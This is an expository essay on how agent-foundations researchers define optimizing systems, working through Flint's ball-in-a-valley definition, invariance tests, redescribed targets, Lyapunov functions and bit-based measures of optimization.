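# Redescribing the target to manufacture invariance in definitions of optimizing systems

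## Optimizing systems and the test of an unchanged target

In engineering, optimization means finding the best value of something, such as the lowest cost or the shortest route. Researchers in agent foundations, a small field that tries to describe goals and agents mathematically, use the word more broadly. For them, an optimizing system is any physical process that reliably brings some part of the world into a particular condition. Examples include a computer program converging on a number, a tree growing to full height, and a crew building a house. The field has no agreed formal definition. *Defining optimization*, one research group's page on its open problems, reports that people mostly feel they know an optimizing system when they see one. The group wants a more precise definition because it expects the danger from powerful AI to come from its ability to optimize its surroundings.

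Many proposed definitions of an optimizing system use a test in which an observer changes the system's circumstances or inner workings and checks whether it still ends up in the same place. That place looks like a goal if the system keeps reaching it, and like a mere result if the system ends up somewhere else each time.

### Flint's ball in a valley

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* (2020) gave a version of this idea that later writers still use. It defines an optimizing system as one that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and keeps tending towards the same target despite perturbations.

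Flint's simplest example is a ball rolling in a valley. A configuration is a description of the system at one moment, and the configuration space is the set of all configurations that the analyst's vocabulary allows. For the ball, the vocabulary might consist of two numbers, position and velocity. The basin of attraction contains every position in the valley from which the ball rolls down. The target set is the bottom of the valley, or several bottoms if the valley has more than one dip. If someone nudges the ball sideways or speeds it up as it rolls, it still comes to rest at a bottom. But if someone carves the ball into a cube, it stops rolling, and a ball placed outside the valley rolls elsewhere or stays put. Flint calls the edge of the basin its outer rim, and says that an optimizing system pushed past its rim dies.

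Robustness therefore comes in degrees. Flint measures it by the number of dimensions along which a system can recover from a push, and by the size of the push. A crew of builders is far more robust than a ball, since they will replace a wall that someone knocks down overnight.

Flint also gives examples of systems that are not optimizing systems. Billiard balls bouncing around a table come to rest, but if someone moves one of them while it is rolling, they come to rest in a different arrangement, so Flint finds no target that stays the same after the disturbance. A satellite knocked out of its orbit has no tendency to return to it. A capped bottle keeps its water in, but its target and its basin are the same set of states (water inside), so the system never moves from a larger set to a smaller one.

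Flint acknowledges that his concept is very close to an older one, the attractor of dynamical systems theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how states change under a fixed rule. *Attraction and Repulsion*, a set of mathematical lecture notes, gives the exact version for a map f that carries each state to the next. A state x belongs to the basin of a closed set A if, for every neighbourhood U of A, however tight, there is a step n₀ after which the state stays inside U for good:

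fⁿ(x) ∈ U for all n ≥ n₀.

A is an attracting set only if f also maps A onto itself and A is stable, meaning roughly that states that start near A stay near it.

Flint equates the attractor with the target set, but it is better here to keep them separate. The endpoint is the configuration or set of configurations in which the system settles, and it depends on f and on where the system starts. An analyst names the target set. If a ball settles at position 0, its endpoint is 0, but an analyst may give its target as "position 0", "within 0.1 of position 0" or "somewhere in the valley", all of which contain the endpoint.

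The analyst also chooses the configuration space. Di Paolo (2006), in lecture slides on machines and their states, defines a system as a set of variables chosen by the observer, but requires that each state determine the next if the system is to obey a definite law. Whether a system converges can depend on which variables are chosen. In December 2025, Daniel C, drawing on work with Aram Ebtekar in thermodynamics, described convergence to an attractor as still a typical picture of optimization, and pointed out that it can't hold for a closed system described in full. The microscopic laws are reversible, so two different complete states never merge into one. For example, a ball comes to rest because friction passes its energy to the ground as heat. Different starting points seem to lead to the same final state only if the description leaves out the molecules, because tracking every molecule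 would show that the final states still differ.

### Pushing the state and changing the mechanism

The phrase "despite perturbations" covers two different interventions. A state perturbation moves the system to another configuration without changing the rule by which it evolves, while a mechanism change alters that rule.

Another of Flint's examples shows the difference with numbers. A short program computes the square root of two by gradient descent, which means taking repeated small steps downhill on a curve. The curve is (x² − 2)², whose low points lie at the two square roots of 2, and with a step size of 0.001 each step replaces the current estimate x by

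x − 0.001 · 4x(x² − 2).

Starting from 1.0, the estimate moves to 1.004 and slowly rises to 1.414. If someone perturbs the state by using a debugger to overwrite the estimate with 5, the next step gives 4.54, and the estimate gradually returns to 1.414. Flint puts every number that the computer can represent in the basin, but the basin is smaller than that. Any estimate from 0.01 to 15.8 leads to 1.414. An estimate of 16 jumps to about −0.26 and then drifts to −1.414, the other root. From 30, each step overshoots by more than the last.

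If someone changes the mechanism by editing the code so that the 2 in the formula becomes a 3, the program runs as smoothly as before but settles at 1.732.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed Flint's essay for the *2020 Review*, a retrospective on that year's posts on the discussion site LessWrong, objected that the words "despite perturbations" add nothing to the definition. She is right about perturbations of the state. Let B be the basin of a target set T under a rule f, so that the system reaches T from every state in B. Suppose a perturbation moves the system to a new state x′ before it reaches T. Under f the future depends only on the present state, so the system then behaves as if it had started at x′. If x′ lies in B, the system still reaches T, and if x′ lies outside B, the definition does not require it to.

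The argument assumes that the pushing stops. For example, if a rule halves a number at every step, the number tends to 0. The effect of adding 1 once fades, but if 1 is added after every step forever, the number settles at 2. However, the same push at every step amounts to a new rule (halve, then add 1), so this exception belongs with changes of mechanism.

The redundancy disappears for those changes, because B is the basin under f. If another rule g replaces f, B no longer determines where the system will go, because g may have the same endpoint, a different one or none. Mathematicians call robustness to disturbed starting points under a fixed rule Lyapunov stability, and robustness to small disturbances of the rule itself structural stability, which Aleksandr Andronov and Lev Pontryagin introduced in 1937. Even structural stability requires less than an unchanged target, since only the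 general pattern of motion has to survive, such as the number of resting points. The edited program still has the same pattern, but its resting points are in new places.

The line between state and mechanism depends on how the system is described. Di Paolo separates a system's variables from the parameters of the law that governs them. Flint treats nearly everything as a variable. His configuration space for the ball includes the valley, and when he adds a robot that pushes the ball along, he counts a change to the robot's code as another physical perturbation of the whole system.

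An analyst can always treat the pair (x, θ) as the state, where θ is the setting of the mechanism and stays fixed unless someone changes it. Kosoy's argument then applies again, because a change in θ is now a push like any other. This can make the clause formally redundant, but the basin is now a set of pairs, and the analyst still has to find out how far it extends in the direction of θ. Knowing that the ball rolls down from every point of this valley is not enough to predict where it would stop in a different valley.

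### Romeo and the iron filings

The idea that an unchanged end is the mark of a mind is much older than Flint's essay. William James used it in the first chapter of *The Principles of Psychology* (1890) to decide which kinds of behaviour belonged in a book about minds.

James contrasts iron filings with Romeo. Filings move straight towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever, even though they could reach the magnet by going around its edge. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in his way, but if a wall separates them, he climbs it or finds another way around. James draws a second contrast between air bubbles and a frog. Bubbles rising through water get stuck beneath an upturned jar, while a frog under the same jar explores, swims back down and escapes past the rim.

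For James, the filings' path is fixed and whether they arrive depends on what happens to lie along it, while the lover's end is fixed and the path can vary without limit. Altered conditions, he writes, give inorganic matter "each time a different apparent end", whereas an intelligent agent changes what it does and arrives at the same end. He explains this by saying that the agent's idea of the end helps to determine the action. The inference has some force, because when a system reaches one place by many routes, no single route explains why it keeps arriving there, and it is natural to look for something in the system that is sensitive to the place itself. Later philosophers divided the pattern into plasticity, the variety of routes, and persistence, the continued arrival under disturbance.

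The wall changes Romeo's surroundings, but James also reports experiments in which physiologists changed the animal itself. They put acid on the right knee of a headless frog, and its right foot wiped the acid off. When they amputated that foot, the frog often used its left foot instead. Eduard Pflüger and George Henry Lewes argued that a mere trigger mechanism would have kept moving the right stump uselessly, and that the switch to the other leg showed a purpose. The evidence was mixed, since the stump sometimes did move that way, and James declined to judge whether their conclusion about the frog was sound. He took from the case the principle that a physiologist credits the spinal cord with intelligence only if the useful result stays the same when the machinery is altered, which is a much stricter test than recovery from a push.

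### The test

The demand is easy to write down. Let θ index the possible mechanisms, with the surroundings included wherever they affect how the state evolves, so that Romeo with a wall and Romeo without one have different values of θ. Let Θ be the range of mechanisms under consideration, and let E(θ) be the endpoint that the system reaches under mechanism θ from a given start. For a target set T, the system passes the invariance test if

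E(θ) ∈ T for every θ in Θ.

If different starting points lead to different endpoints, or the system settles into a set of configurations, E(θ) includes all of them, and each must lie in T.

Flint's program can serve as a test case. Its mechanism has two adjustable parts, the step size and the constant whose square root it is meant to compute. Let T be the interval from 1.40 to 1.43, and suppose every run starts at 1.0.

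| Step size | Constant | Endpoint | In T? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 2 | 1.414 | yes |
| 0.01 | 2 | 1.414 | yes |
| 0.2 | 2 | does not settle | no |
| 0.001 | 3 | 1.732 | no |

The program passes if Θ contains only step sizes between 0.001 and 0.01, with the constant held at 2, but fails if Θ also contains a constant of 3 or a step size of 0.2. A verdict therefore means little without a stated range, and a wider range makes a pass harder to achieve and more informative.

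Kosoy's own account of agency relies on a wide range of θ. In her review, which now appears beneath *The ground of optimization*, she proposes that agency is optimization plus learning: an agent can steer a whole class of universes towards an outcome without knowing in advance which of them it is in. Here the universes are values of θ, and the agent has to learn which θ it faces and bring about E(θ) ∈ T across all of them. A ball in a valley learns nothing, yet Flint's definition admits it, so in her view the definition leaves out something essential to AI. *Defining optimization* tends to accept attractors as optimizers, though dull ones, and calls the more interesting cases agents.

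The target set T needs to be specified as carefully as the range. If T is the whole configuration space, every system passes under every mechanism, which is one reason Flint requires the target to be small. But requiring a small target isn't enough, as his satellite example shows. Flint says a satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit after a push. Later in the same essay, he uses a satellite in orbit as an example of a system that loops stably through states in its target set. The satellite moves the same way in both cases, but the target in the first case is one particular orbit, while the second description holds after a push only if the target is something looser, such as being in orbit at all.

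James, too, had to name an end before he could say that the filings failed to reach it. He chose contact with the magnet. If he had chosen "as near to the magnet as a straight pull will bring them", the filings would have reached that end whether or not the card was in place.

The formula contains a single letter T, which suggests a single set that stays fixed while θ varies. A phrase in ordinary language may not refer to a fixed set. "The bottom of the valley" can mean a spot on the map or the lowest point of whatever valley the ball is in. These are the same place until someone reshapes the valley. After that, the two readings refer to different places, and whether the ball passes the test depends on who chose T and which reading they used.

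## How "the lowest point" lets the ball pass

A single ball and a single bowl are enough to separate the two readings. Let the ball's position x be a number between −5 and 5, and let the height of the bowl at x be

V(x) = (x − a)²/2,

where a, also between −5 and 5, is the position of the lowest point. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the bowl is full of something like honey, so that the ball has no momentum and its speed depends only on the slope beneath it:

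dx/dt = −(x − a).

A ball that starts at x₀ is at a + (x₀ − a)e^(−t) after time t. Its distance from a shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 in each unit of time, so the ball settles at a wherever in the range it starts. Here a is the mechanism θ, and the endpoint is E(a) = a.

With a = 0, a ball released at 3 comes within 0.1 of position 0 after 3.4 units of time and stays there. If someone pushes it to −4, it comes back. This is undisputed recovery from a state perturbation. Reshaping the bowl so that a = 2 changes the mechanism, and the ball then leaves position 0 and settles at 2.

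The ball fails the invariance test if the target is fixed as "within 0.1 of position 0". It stops 1.9 units outside that target, and would have passed only if a had stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. If the target is mechanism-relative, "the lowest point of whatever bowl this is", the ball passes for every value of a. The ball moves the same way in both cases, so the results differ only because of the choice of target.

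### A heater that reaches a fixed target

Some systems don't need this help. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the example of an office that someone wants to keep within 2 degrees of 20°C. The job takes a thermostat and a heating or cooling system strong enough to offset the weather, and without them the room drifts towards the outdoor temperature. In symbols, let T be the room's temperature, T_out the temperature outside, k the rate at which heat leaks through the walls, and u the heat supplied, measured in degrees per hour:

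dT/dt = −k(T − T_out) + u.

With no heating, u is 0. If k is 1, the room's equation is then the ball's equation with different letters, so an unheated room behaves like a ball in a bowl whose lowest point is the outdoor temperature.

A common way to do better is integral control, in which the controller keeps adjusting the heat supply for as long as any error remains:

du/dt = c(20 − T).

The heat supply rises while the room is below 20 and falls while it is above 20. The system can rest only when both rates of change are zero, which requires T = 20 by the second equation and u = k(20 − T_out) by the first. The weather and the walls determine how much heat the room needs, but not the temperature at which it settles.

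It remains to check that the system gets there. Write e for the temperature's deviation from 20 and v for the heat supply's deviation from its resting value. Then de/dt = −ke + v and dv/dt = −ce, and the solutions are built from terms e^(λt), where

λ² + kλ + c = 0.

If k and c are positive, both values of λ have a negative real part, so the deviations shrink to zero for any T_out. If k² is less than 4c, the room's temperature swings above and below 20 as it settles.

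For comparison, a jammed heater might supply 7.5 degrees per hour regardless of the temperature. With k = 0.5, the three rooms settle as follows.

| Outdoor temperature | Unheated room | Jammed heater | Integral control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
| −10 | −10 | 5 | 20 |
| 30 | 30 | 45 | 20 |

On a 5-degree day, the thermometer reads the same with the jammed heater as with the working one. A change in the weather separates them, but only because the target is a fixed number. If an analyst instead chose "the temperature at which heat leaks out as fast as it comes in" as the target, all three rooms would pass the test on all three days.

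The heater succeeds only within limits. On the 30°C day, u has to be −5, so the equipment must be able to cool. On the −10°C day, it has to supply 15 degrees per hour, and a heater with a maximum of 10 would leave the room at 10°C. The range Θ also keeps the set point fixed at 20°C, since turning the dial to 22 would move the endpoint and raises a separate problem. Within those limits, the heater passes a test that the ball fails, and a definition that counts both as passing does not distinguish them.

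### The general construction

The bowl happens to come with a convenient phrase, "the lowest point", but the trick needs no such phrase. The invariance test required E(θ) ∈ T for every θ in Θ. If the target may depend on the mechanism, the requirement becomes E(θ) ∈ T(θ). Now choose

T(θ) = E(θ),

and the system passes if its endpoint lies within its endpoint, which is true of every system under every mechanism. Nothing about the system went into the argument, so the pass gives no information about it.

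A redescribed target can often be put in ordinary words. When someone edits Flint's program so that it settles at 1.732 instead of 1.414, it still reaches "the square root of whatever constant is in the formula", which sounds like a sensible account of what the program is for. The jammed heater's "temperature at which heat leaks out as fast as it comes in" sounds like a law of physics. Both descriptions were made by redescribing the target to fit where the system settles, and how natural they sound is a poor guide to whether the target rules out any outcome.

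Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that anyone can interpret any system with outputs as if it had a goal. For example, a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° can be interpreted as having the goal of doing so, and a rock as having the goal of rolling down a hill, or even of convincing all observers that it is a rock. They connect this to a known result about inferring goals from behaviour, which is that a reward function that gives zero for everything is consistent with whatever a system does.

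That zero reward resembles a target set that contains the whole configuration space, because any behavior satisfies both. The choice T(θ) = E(θ) instead picks the smallest target that the system could possibly reach, so Flint's requirement that the target be small rules out the whole-space target but not this one. Abel and colleagues conclude that whether a system has a meaningful goal depends on a reference point that the observer chooses arbitrarily. The construction alone supports the weaker claim that a pass is uninformative until something limits the rules an analyst may use to name the target.

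Billiard balls need a longer rule. Their final arrangement depends on the table and on each ball's starting position and speed, so the endpoint is E(θ, x₀), and a rule based only on the table can't specify it. The analyst has to write T(θ, x₀) = E(θ, x₀), or "the arrangement to which these positions and speeds lead on this table", and read x₀ as the state just after the latest push. Then the billiard balls pass too. (Merging all the possible final arrangements into one large set would also work, but that is a different device with different drawbacks.) Allowing the rule to refer to the mechanism but not to the starting state would exclude the billiard balls. The ball in the bowl would still pass, because "the lowest point" doesn't refer to the starting state.

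Excluding the ball on physical grounds does not help either. *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent* (2026), a study of simulated creatures, describes a proposal by Heylighen (2023), who treats goal-directedness as convergence to an attractor but restricts it to systems far from equilibrium, roughly those that a constant flow of energy keeps going. He adds the restriction because people do not intuitively regard a ball returning to the bottom of a bowl as goal-directed. This excludes the ball but not the jammed heater, which burns fuel all day and holds its room well away from the outdoor temperature, so it still passes by the same redescription as before.

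### One fixed set in a larger space

Flint's definition already requires a single target set, chosen before anyone changes the mechanism. If a configuration is just a value of x, this requirement blocks the redescription, and the ball fails because {0} and {2} are different sets.

But Flint's configuration space includes the valley as well as the ball, so a configuration is a pair (x, a), giving the position of the ball and the position of the lowest point. All the pairs together form a square with sides of length 10. The motion is

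dx/dt = −(x − a), da/dt = 0,

so the ball rolls and the bowl stays as it is until someone reshapes it. Now take as the target every pair in which the ball is within 0.1 of the lowest point:

D = {(x, a) : |x − a| ≤ 0.1}.

D is a fixed, narrow band along the diagonal of the square. Suppose the system is at rest at (0, 0), inside the band. Reshaping the bowl moves the system to (0, 2), outside the band. The ball then rolls until the system reaches (2, 2), which is inside again. The system has returned to a fixed target after being pushed out of it, as Flint's definition requires.

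The band is also slightly smaller than the original target, so no upper limit on the target's size would rule out the band without also ruling out the original. The two triangles that the band leaves uncovered have legs of 9.9 and a combined area of 98.01, so the band covers 1.99 of the square's 100 units of area. The original target, "within 0.1 of position 0", is a vertical strip in the same square with an area of 2.

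Engineers often aim for sets that, like the band, tie two coordinates together instead of specifying a place, so this feature doesn't make the band contrived. *On topological properties of closed attractors* (Jongeneel, 2025) lists diagonals, which are sets of the form {(x, x)}, among the practical reasons for studying attractors of this kind. They arise in the design of observers, which are programs that estimate the hidden state of a machine. An observer succeeds when its estimate matches the true state, so its target is a diagonal, and a ban on diagonals would rule that target out.

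The form of the formula also can't settle the matter, because it changes with the choice of coordinate. Let y = x − a, the ball's position measured from the lowest point. The band is then |y| ≤ 0.1, while the original fixed target becomes |y + a| ≤ 0.1, which now appears to depend on the bowl. An observer moving with the bottom of the bowl would describe the ball as always returning to the same place.

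The same redescription works for any target defined relative to the mechanism. If a rule T(θ) gives the target for each θ, the set of all pairs (x, θ) with x in T(θ) is a fixed set in the joint space. Mathematicians routinely add variables this way. Jongeneel mentions a standard version for rules that change over time, in which time becomes an extra coordinate s with ds/dt = 1, and the rule for the enlarged system no longer changes.

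The argument works less well for the billiard balls. To copy it, the analyst would add a record *r* of the starting state and take as the target all pairs (*x*, *r*) in which *x* is the arrangement that *r* leads to. If nobody interferes, the balls reach this target. But if someone moves a ball while it is rolling, *x* changes and *r* does not, so the balls come to rest somewhere other than where *r* leads. The analyst would have to stipulate that every push also rewrites the record. The bowl needed no such stipulation, because reshaping the bowl is itself a change in *a*. Flint's requirement of a fixed target set therefore excludes the billiard balls, as he wanted, unless the analyst adds that stipulation or enlarges the target, but it does not exclude the ball in a reshaped bowl.

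Flint may not have wanted to exclude the ball. He gives its target as the set of local minima, which fits the band. But when he discusses what he calls retargetability, the ease with which a tiny change can give a system a different target, he treats the target as a place. He says that no microscopic change to the ball and valley will generally make the ball roll to a different target location. If the target were the band, no reshaping of the valley, however large, would give the ball a new target.

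### Making a landscape out of the motion

So far "the lowest point" has applied to things with an actual shape, such as bowls and valleys. The problem extends beyond them, because a family of theorems shows that for any system that settles in a stable way, a mathematician can construct a landscape in which the endpoint is lowest.

The central idea is the Lyapunov function, which assigns each state a number that never rises as the system evolves. Aleksandr Lyapunov used such functions to prove stability. If a function falls along every path and is lowest at some resting point, the system is stable there. Converse Lyapunov theorems start from stability and prove that such a function exists. *Approximation of Lyapunov Functions from Noisy Data* (2016) credits Massera with the first main result of this kind.

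Jongeneel's proofs include a general version. Suppose a closed set A is asymptotically stable (both stable and attracting) and the convergence is uniform. Then, under mild conditions on the space, there is a continuous function on the basin of A that is zero on A, positive elsewhere, and strictly decreasing along every path outside A. *Morse Theory of Attractors via Lyapunov Functions* (Li, 2010) extends such a function beyond the basin, so that it equals 0 on the attractor and 1 outside the basin, and decreases along paths in between.

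The ball shows how one can build such a function from the motion alone. Start the ball at x, follow it forever, and add up the square of its distance from the endpoint:

W(x) = ∫₀^∞ (x − a)² e^(−2t) dt = (x − a)²/2.

This is exactly the shape of the bowl, so someone who had only a film of the ball, with the bowl edited out, could have recovered it. The sum must fall as the ball moves, because less of the journey remains to be added up at each later moment. The same calculation for the unheated room gives (T − T_out)²/(2k), which is also bowl-shaped, with its lowest point at the outdoor temperature, even though the room contains no physical bowl.

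This integral is finite only if the system converges quickly enough. Bernardi, Sensi and Wiseman (2026), in *Recurrent sets and Lyapunov functions*, set out a construction that avoids the difficulty for flows on compact spaces, which for present purposes are closed and bounded ones. Let A be an attractor, let A* be the set of states that never approach it, and let φ_t(x) be the state that x reaches after time t. The construction has three steps:

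ℓ(x) = d(x, A) / (d(x, A) + d(x, A*)),

k(x) = the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of ℓ(φ_t(x)) over all t ≥ 0,

h(x) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−s) k(φ_s(x)) ds.

The function ℓ measures how far x is from A relative to its distance from A*, so it is 0 on A and 1 on A*. It may rise for a while if the path swings outwards before approaching A. Replacing ℓ with k, the highest value of ℓ still to come, prevents any rise, because moving along the path only removes values from those that remain. But k can stay level for a time, so the final function h averages k over the future, with more weight on the near future. This makes h fall strictly on the way from A* to A. The construction uses both φ and A, so anyone who applies it must already know how the system moves and where it ends up.

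The quantity that falls need not be height. An ordinary ball, without the honey, rolls past the bottom and climbs the other side, so its height goes up and down. McLachlan, Quispel and Robidoux, in *A unified approach to Hamiltonian systems, Poisson systems, gradient systems*, include the case of a particle with friction, whose total energy can serve instead. If the speed is w and the friction coefficient is α, the energy falls at the rate αw². They also prove that, under mild conditions, any system with a Lyapunov function V can be put in the form

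dx/dt = L(x)∇V(x),

where ∇V is the slope of V and L(x) is a matrix that never turns the motion uphill. Systems that look nothing like a ball on a slope can be written as though the slope were driving them.

Kvalheim and Sontag (2025), in *Global linearization of asymptotically stable systems without hyperbolicity*, go further for systems with a single stable resting point. Under mild conditions, they prove that there are coordinates y, covering the whole basin, in which the motion is simply

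dy/dt = −y,

which is descent on the bowl ‖y‖²/2. With one coordinate, this is the honey-filled bowl with a = 0. The heater with integral control also qualifies, for any given weather and walls. In suitable coordinates it is a ball in a two-dimensional bowl.

It is hard to see how having a lowest point could distinguish an optimizing system, since the heater and the unheated room both have one. When the weather changes, the heater's lowest point stays at T = 20, while the unheated room's moves with the weather. The theorem's coordinates hide this difference because the analyst chooses new ones for each mechanism and always puts the resting point at 0.

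In 1999, Grüne, Sontag and Wirth proved a closely related result for systems of any dimension except 4 and 5 in *Asymptotic stability equals exponential stability, and ISS equals finite energy gain*, subtitled "if you twist your eyes". They saw no practical consequences, since finding the right coordinates is no easier than establishing stability. For the same reason, finding that a system reaches the lowest point of a landscape made from its own motion can't count as further evidence about the system.

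Charles Conley's 1978 theorem, which covers systems with several attractors, cycles or more complicated behaviour, relies on a loose notion of return called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if the system can get back to it with the help of occasional jumps, however small the jumps are required to be. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, compare this to an adversary who manipulates a computer's rounding errors to convince its user that the system is on a cycle. Conley proved that every continuous flow on a compact space has a continuous function that stays constant along chain recurrent motion and strictly decreases along all other motion.

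Some systems have no descent part. A frictionless pendulum and a satellite that keeps to its orbit both repeat their motion, so all their states are recurrent and Conley's function never decreases. These systems have no lowest point to reach in this sense, although they still meet the definition under the cruder choice T(θ) = E(θ).

Milionis and colleagues show that a system can fail to reach a target defined independently of its dynamics. They ask whether players who repeatedly adjust their strategies in a game end up at a Nash equilibrium, where no player gains by changing strategy alone. The payoffs determine the set of equilibria, whatever rule the players use to adjust. For some games, no continuous and memoryless rule leads to a Nash equilibrium from every starting point. Every rule does lead to its own chain recurrent set, so players would always reach a target defined that way.

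### Which descriptions can fail

If "lowest" refers to a function made from the motion, the ball cannot miss the lowest point. If it refers to the measured height of a physical surface, it can. Consider a surface with two dips:

V(x) = (x² − 1)² + 0.3x.

The left dip is near x = −1.04, at a height of −0.31. The right dip is near 0.96, at a height of 0.29, and a ridge near 0.08 separates them. A ball that moves downhill from 0.5 stops near 0.96, which is 0.6 higher than the bottom of the other dip. It has failed to reach the lowest point. (A Lyapunov function built for the right-hand basin would be zero at 0.96, and by that measure the same ball has succeeded.)

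"A local minimum", meaning a point lower than its immediate surroundings, is a weaker description, and the ball at 0.96 satisfies it. But a ball can fail to satisfy this description too. On the surface V(x) = (x − 3)³, the ground levels out at 3 and then drops away to the left. A ball released at 4 moves ever more slowly towards 3 and never gets past it, although 3 is not a minimum of any kind. In a rough valley, a real ball may stick on the slope. The robot that Flint adds to the valley provides another case, because flipping a sign in its code could make it take the ball to the highest point instead of the lowest. That change would count as a failure under both "the lowest point" and "a local minimum".

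If the target is "wherever it stops", the description can fail only when the system never stops. With a step size of 0.2, Flint's program never settles, and its estimate keeps moving between −1.81 and 1.81. Even systems that always move downhill may not settle. *Long time behaviors for 3D cubic damped Klein-Gordon equations in inhomogeneous mediums* (2015) notes that their bounded solutions generally converge, with some exceptions. An analyst can remove this risk too by choosing "whatever states it keeps coming back to, or ever closer to" as the target. Mathematicians call this the limit set, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that it is never empty on a compact space.

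| Target | Bowl moved to a = 2 | Two dips, released at 0.5 | Ledge at 3, released at 4 | Frictionless pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of position 0 | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| The lowest point of the surface | passes | fails | fails | fails |
| A local minimum | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Wherever it stops | passes | passes | passes | fails |
| The states it keeps coming back to | passes | passes | passes | passes |

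Researchers who want to find faults in a system define its target separately from its behaviour. *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) studies programs trained to walk to a given cell of a grid. Because the grid is finite and the trained program always makes the same move from the same cell, every walk must end in a cell where the program stays or in a loop. The study sorts the starting cells by where they lead, and counts a walk as a failure if it ends in the wrong cell or in a loop. It can identify these failures only because the goal cell was chosen separately from the program's behaviour. If the target were "whatever this program ends up doing", even a program stuck in a loop would count as successful.

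The first column of the table shows why the original example is ambiguous. When only a changes, the last four descriptions always pick out the same position, so moving the bowl cannot reveal which of them is the target. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises the general problem of how to tell a system directed at one goal from a system directed at a more finely specified one. Widening Θ to include a second dip, a ledge or a flipped sign partly addresses this problem, because these changes separate descriptions that agree on every simple bowl.

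A rule that a target counts only if the system could have missed it under some mechanism in Θ would still let the ball pass. The rule would reject "the states it keeps coming back to" for every system, and "wherever it stops" for any system that always stops. But it would accept "the lowest point", because some surfaces trap a ball in the higher of two dips. An analyst could include one such surface in Θ to show that the target is a real one, then report that the ball reaches the lowest point on every surface with a single dip, and call the ball an optimizing system over that narrower range.

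## Merging endpoints, adding dimensions and choosing how to measure size

The ball always stops at "the lowest point" because that target moves with the bowl. An analyst who has to keep the target in one place can instead enlarge it to contain every point where the ball might stop. Flint's requirement that the target be small rules this out in the simplest case. But the size of a target depends on which variables the analyst includes and how the analyst measures them, so a target that is large in one description can be tiny in another.

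### The price of a merged target

Take the same ball, with positions from −5 to 5 and a tolerance of 0.1, and suppose that the lowest point of the bowl may lie anywhere from −A to A. A target that contains every endpoint runs from −A − 0.1 to A + 0.1, so its share of the configuration space is

(2A + 0.2)/10.

The ball reaches this target in every bowl in the range, and the target is a fixed set of positions defined without reference to the bowl.

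It helps to express size in bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* reviews a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, divides by the number of all outcomes, and takes the negative logarithm to base 2. The second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good. The matching quantity for a target set is

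bits = log₂(size of basin / size of target).

In the comments on his essay, Flint proposed the same comparison between target and basin as a measure of the degree of optimization. A commenter had asked about a rock that sits in a box and does nothing. Its target and basin are the same size, so its degree of optimization is zero.

The ball's basin is the whole range of positions, which gives these scores:

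| Lowest point may lie between | Merged target covers | Bits, merged target | Bits, "within 0.1 of the lowest point" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 (A = 0) | 2% | 5.64 | 5.64 |
| −2 and 2 (A = 2) | 42% | 1.25 | 5.64 |
| −4.9 and 4.9 (A = 4.9) | 100% | 0 | 5.64 |

As the range of bowls widens, the merged target grows and its score drops, until the target is the whole space. The mechanism-relative target in the last column covers 2% of the positions in any one bowl, so its score never drops, and the target also stays small in the joint space of ball and bowl. A limit on target size therefore restricts merging but doesn't prevent defining the target relative to the mechanism.

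Even the restraint on merging is weak if the analyst tries only a few bowls. With two bowls, at a = 0 and a = 2, the merged target is two short intervals that together cover 4% of the space. It scores 4.64 bits, one less than before. Merging k endpoints that don't overlap lowers the score by log₂ k bits, and it takes fifty bowls to bring the ball's score to zero.

The rate at which the merged target grows is still informative. Suppose the outdoor temperature varies from −10 to 30°C and the tolerance is 2 degrees. The unheated room's merged target runs from −12 to 32°C, while the target for the room with integral control still runs from 18 to 22°C. The unheated room's target is eleven times as wide, a difference of 3.46 bits, and calculating this doesn't require naming 20°C in advance. However, the difference depends on the tolerance, and rises to 7.65 bits at 0.1 degrees.

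Merging is a kind of coarse-graining. A coarse-graining is a map π from configurations to labels, and the analyst needs one that sends every endpoint to the same label ℓ:

π(E(θ)) = ℓ for every θ in Θ.

The target is then the set of all configurations labelled ℓ. In the extreme case, a constant map gives every configuration the same label, so every system passes with a score of 0 bits.

The analyst can avoid the lower score by counting labels instead of configurations. Suppose the analyst labels everything from −2.1 to 2.1 "middle" and divides the remaining positions into 58 intervals of 0.1, each with its own label. "Middle" is then one of 59 labels and scores 5.88 bits, so it appears more precise than the original target, although the same set scored 1.25 bits when the analyst measured its length. Preventing this requires weighting each label by the size of the set of configurations it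 covers, so the analyst must first decide how to measure such sets.

### Billiard balls at rest and a satellite as scrap

A commenter asked Flint why the target for the billiard table couldn't be every state in which all the balls are stationary. Flint agreed that the table qualifies as an optimizing system under that description, just as a ball rolling down a hill does.

The target in which all the balls are stationary merges every possible final arrangement, but it can still be a very small part of the configuration space. Suppose the space records the position and velocity of fifteen balls, and a ball counts as stationary if it moves at less than 1% of its top speed. Velocity on a table has two components, so the slow velocities take up a ten-thousandth of the area of all possible velocities. That gives 13.3 bits per ball and 199 bits for the table, compared with 5.64 bits for the ball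 in the bowl. If the analyst records only positions, the same target is the whole space and scores 0 bits.

A researcher at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, whose comments a colleague posted beneath Flint's essay, similarly redescribed the satellite's target, which Flint had taken to be a particular orbit. She pointed out that atmospheric drag and the pressure of sunlight slowly bring a satellite down, so it does tend towards "a scorched pile of junk on the surface of the Earth". It will still tend towards that end after any push too weak to send it out of orbit altogether.

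If the target is scrap anywhere on Earth, its endpoints are spread over 510 million square kilometres. But a layer 10 metres thick over that whole surface takes up only about one part in 270,000 of the space between the ground and an altitude of 2,000 kilometres, so the target scores 18 bits, counting positions alone. Merging the bowls' endpoints gives a low score because they spread out along the only dimension there is. Merging can still leave a high score when the endpoints lie in a thin slice of a larger space, as they do here and on the billiard table.

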